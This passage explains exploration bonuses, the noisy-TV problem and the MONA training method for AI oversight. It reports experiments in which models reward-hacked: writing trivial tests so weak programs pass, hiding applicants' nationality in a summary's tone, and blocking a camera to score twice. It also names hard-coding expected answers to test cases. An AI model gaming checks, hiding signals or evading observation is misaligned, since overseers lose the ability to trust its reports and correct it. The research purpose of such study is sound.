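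An *exploration bonus* rewards learning immediately, without waiting for its results. One common version gives larger rewards for situations the system has rarely encountered, and another rewards surprise, measured by the error in the system's prediction of what will happen next. As the system learns about a situation, the bonus for it shrinks and the system moves on to others.

The bonus does not shrink if the surprise is random. Suppose it equals the squared error of the system's prediction. An unfamiliar room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, ½ on the next and ¼ after that, for a total that never exceeds 2. A machine that flips a coin gives ¼ at every step forever, because the best possible prediction of a coin is always off by a half. After 100 steps the system has collected 25 from the machine and learned nothing. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, named after an agent in a maze that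 stops to watch a television showing random static. Basing the bonus on visit counts does not avoid the problem, because each new pattern of static is new to the system. A designer can instead reward improvement in the predictions, which is zero for a coin, but improvement is harder to measure than error.

A bonus for information can also discourage tool-building. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) analyses systems that choose experiments by how much they will reveal, per unit of cost, within a fixed number of steps. Suppose an astronomer can photograph a star through a weak telescope tonight or spend a year building a better one. Building reveals nothing about the star until the telescope is ready. If the system looks ahead less than a year, it will always choose the photograph, even if the photograph would reveal very little. The proof covers systems that follow this rule, and applies to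 others only as far as their choices resemble it.

### Approval by a far-sighted overseer

Longer horizons also make it easier for a system to learn a harmful plan that takes several steps. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) guards against this by rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be later, instead of according to the later results. The overseer may not base this forecast on those results.

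Its main experiments compare MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a poor program could pass. MONA did not use the program's reward to train the test-writing step. The model earned less reward under MONA, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

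In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. It did not learn to do this with MONA. But when the overseer based its approval on how a frozen copy of the model would decide from each summary, the hidden signals returned because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

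The third experiment uses a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the original results from their published data, then replaced the exact approval with estimates from a model that learned from examples.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
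|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer seems safe only because its agent mostly failed at the task. An agent that cannot push one box into the hole has little chance to cheat with two. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have produced either good behaviour or cheating. The original grid experiment suggests that some error in the approval is tolerable. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizon still gave good results without cheating.

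Whether the system invests well therefore depends on the accuracy of the overseer's forecasts. In the earlier ten-step job, the tool is worth building if the remaining eight steps yield more than 10 units, so the system learns to build it only if the overseer expects more than 1.25 units per step with the tool. A forecast on the wrong side of that threshold teaches the system to skip a worthwhile tool or build one that isn't worth it. Ordinary training on the final result would eventually correct either mistake, but MONA does not train on that result.

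Excluding the result from the overseer's approval can be an advantage for exploration. In the earlier example, trying the new method was right on average, but a failed trial scored 5.25 below the expected total. If the overseer estimates the trial's value without seeing the result, a failed trial scores only 0.75 below, because the approval already includes the value of what the trial could teach. Like the exploration contract, this protects a sensible attempt that happens to fail.

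*MONA* proves that perfect approval leads to the best possible behaviour, and that approval based on how an expert would continue gives results at least as good as the expert's. A system can therefore surpass the expert by choosing better individual steps. The overseer could improve the forecasts behind its approval by consulting a prediction market or commissioning a research project. But a stronger forecaster may correctly predict that a step will earn a high reward without noticing that the reward comes from cheating.

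MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also gives up good plans that the overseer cannot understand in advance. An overseer would not have approved the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. The 2025 paper therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct their cheating, and proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. Such a system might find valuable investments that no person would think of, and under MONA it would have no incentive to make them.
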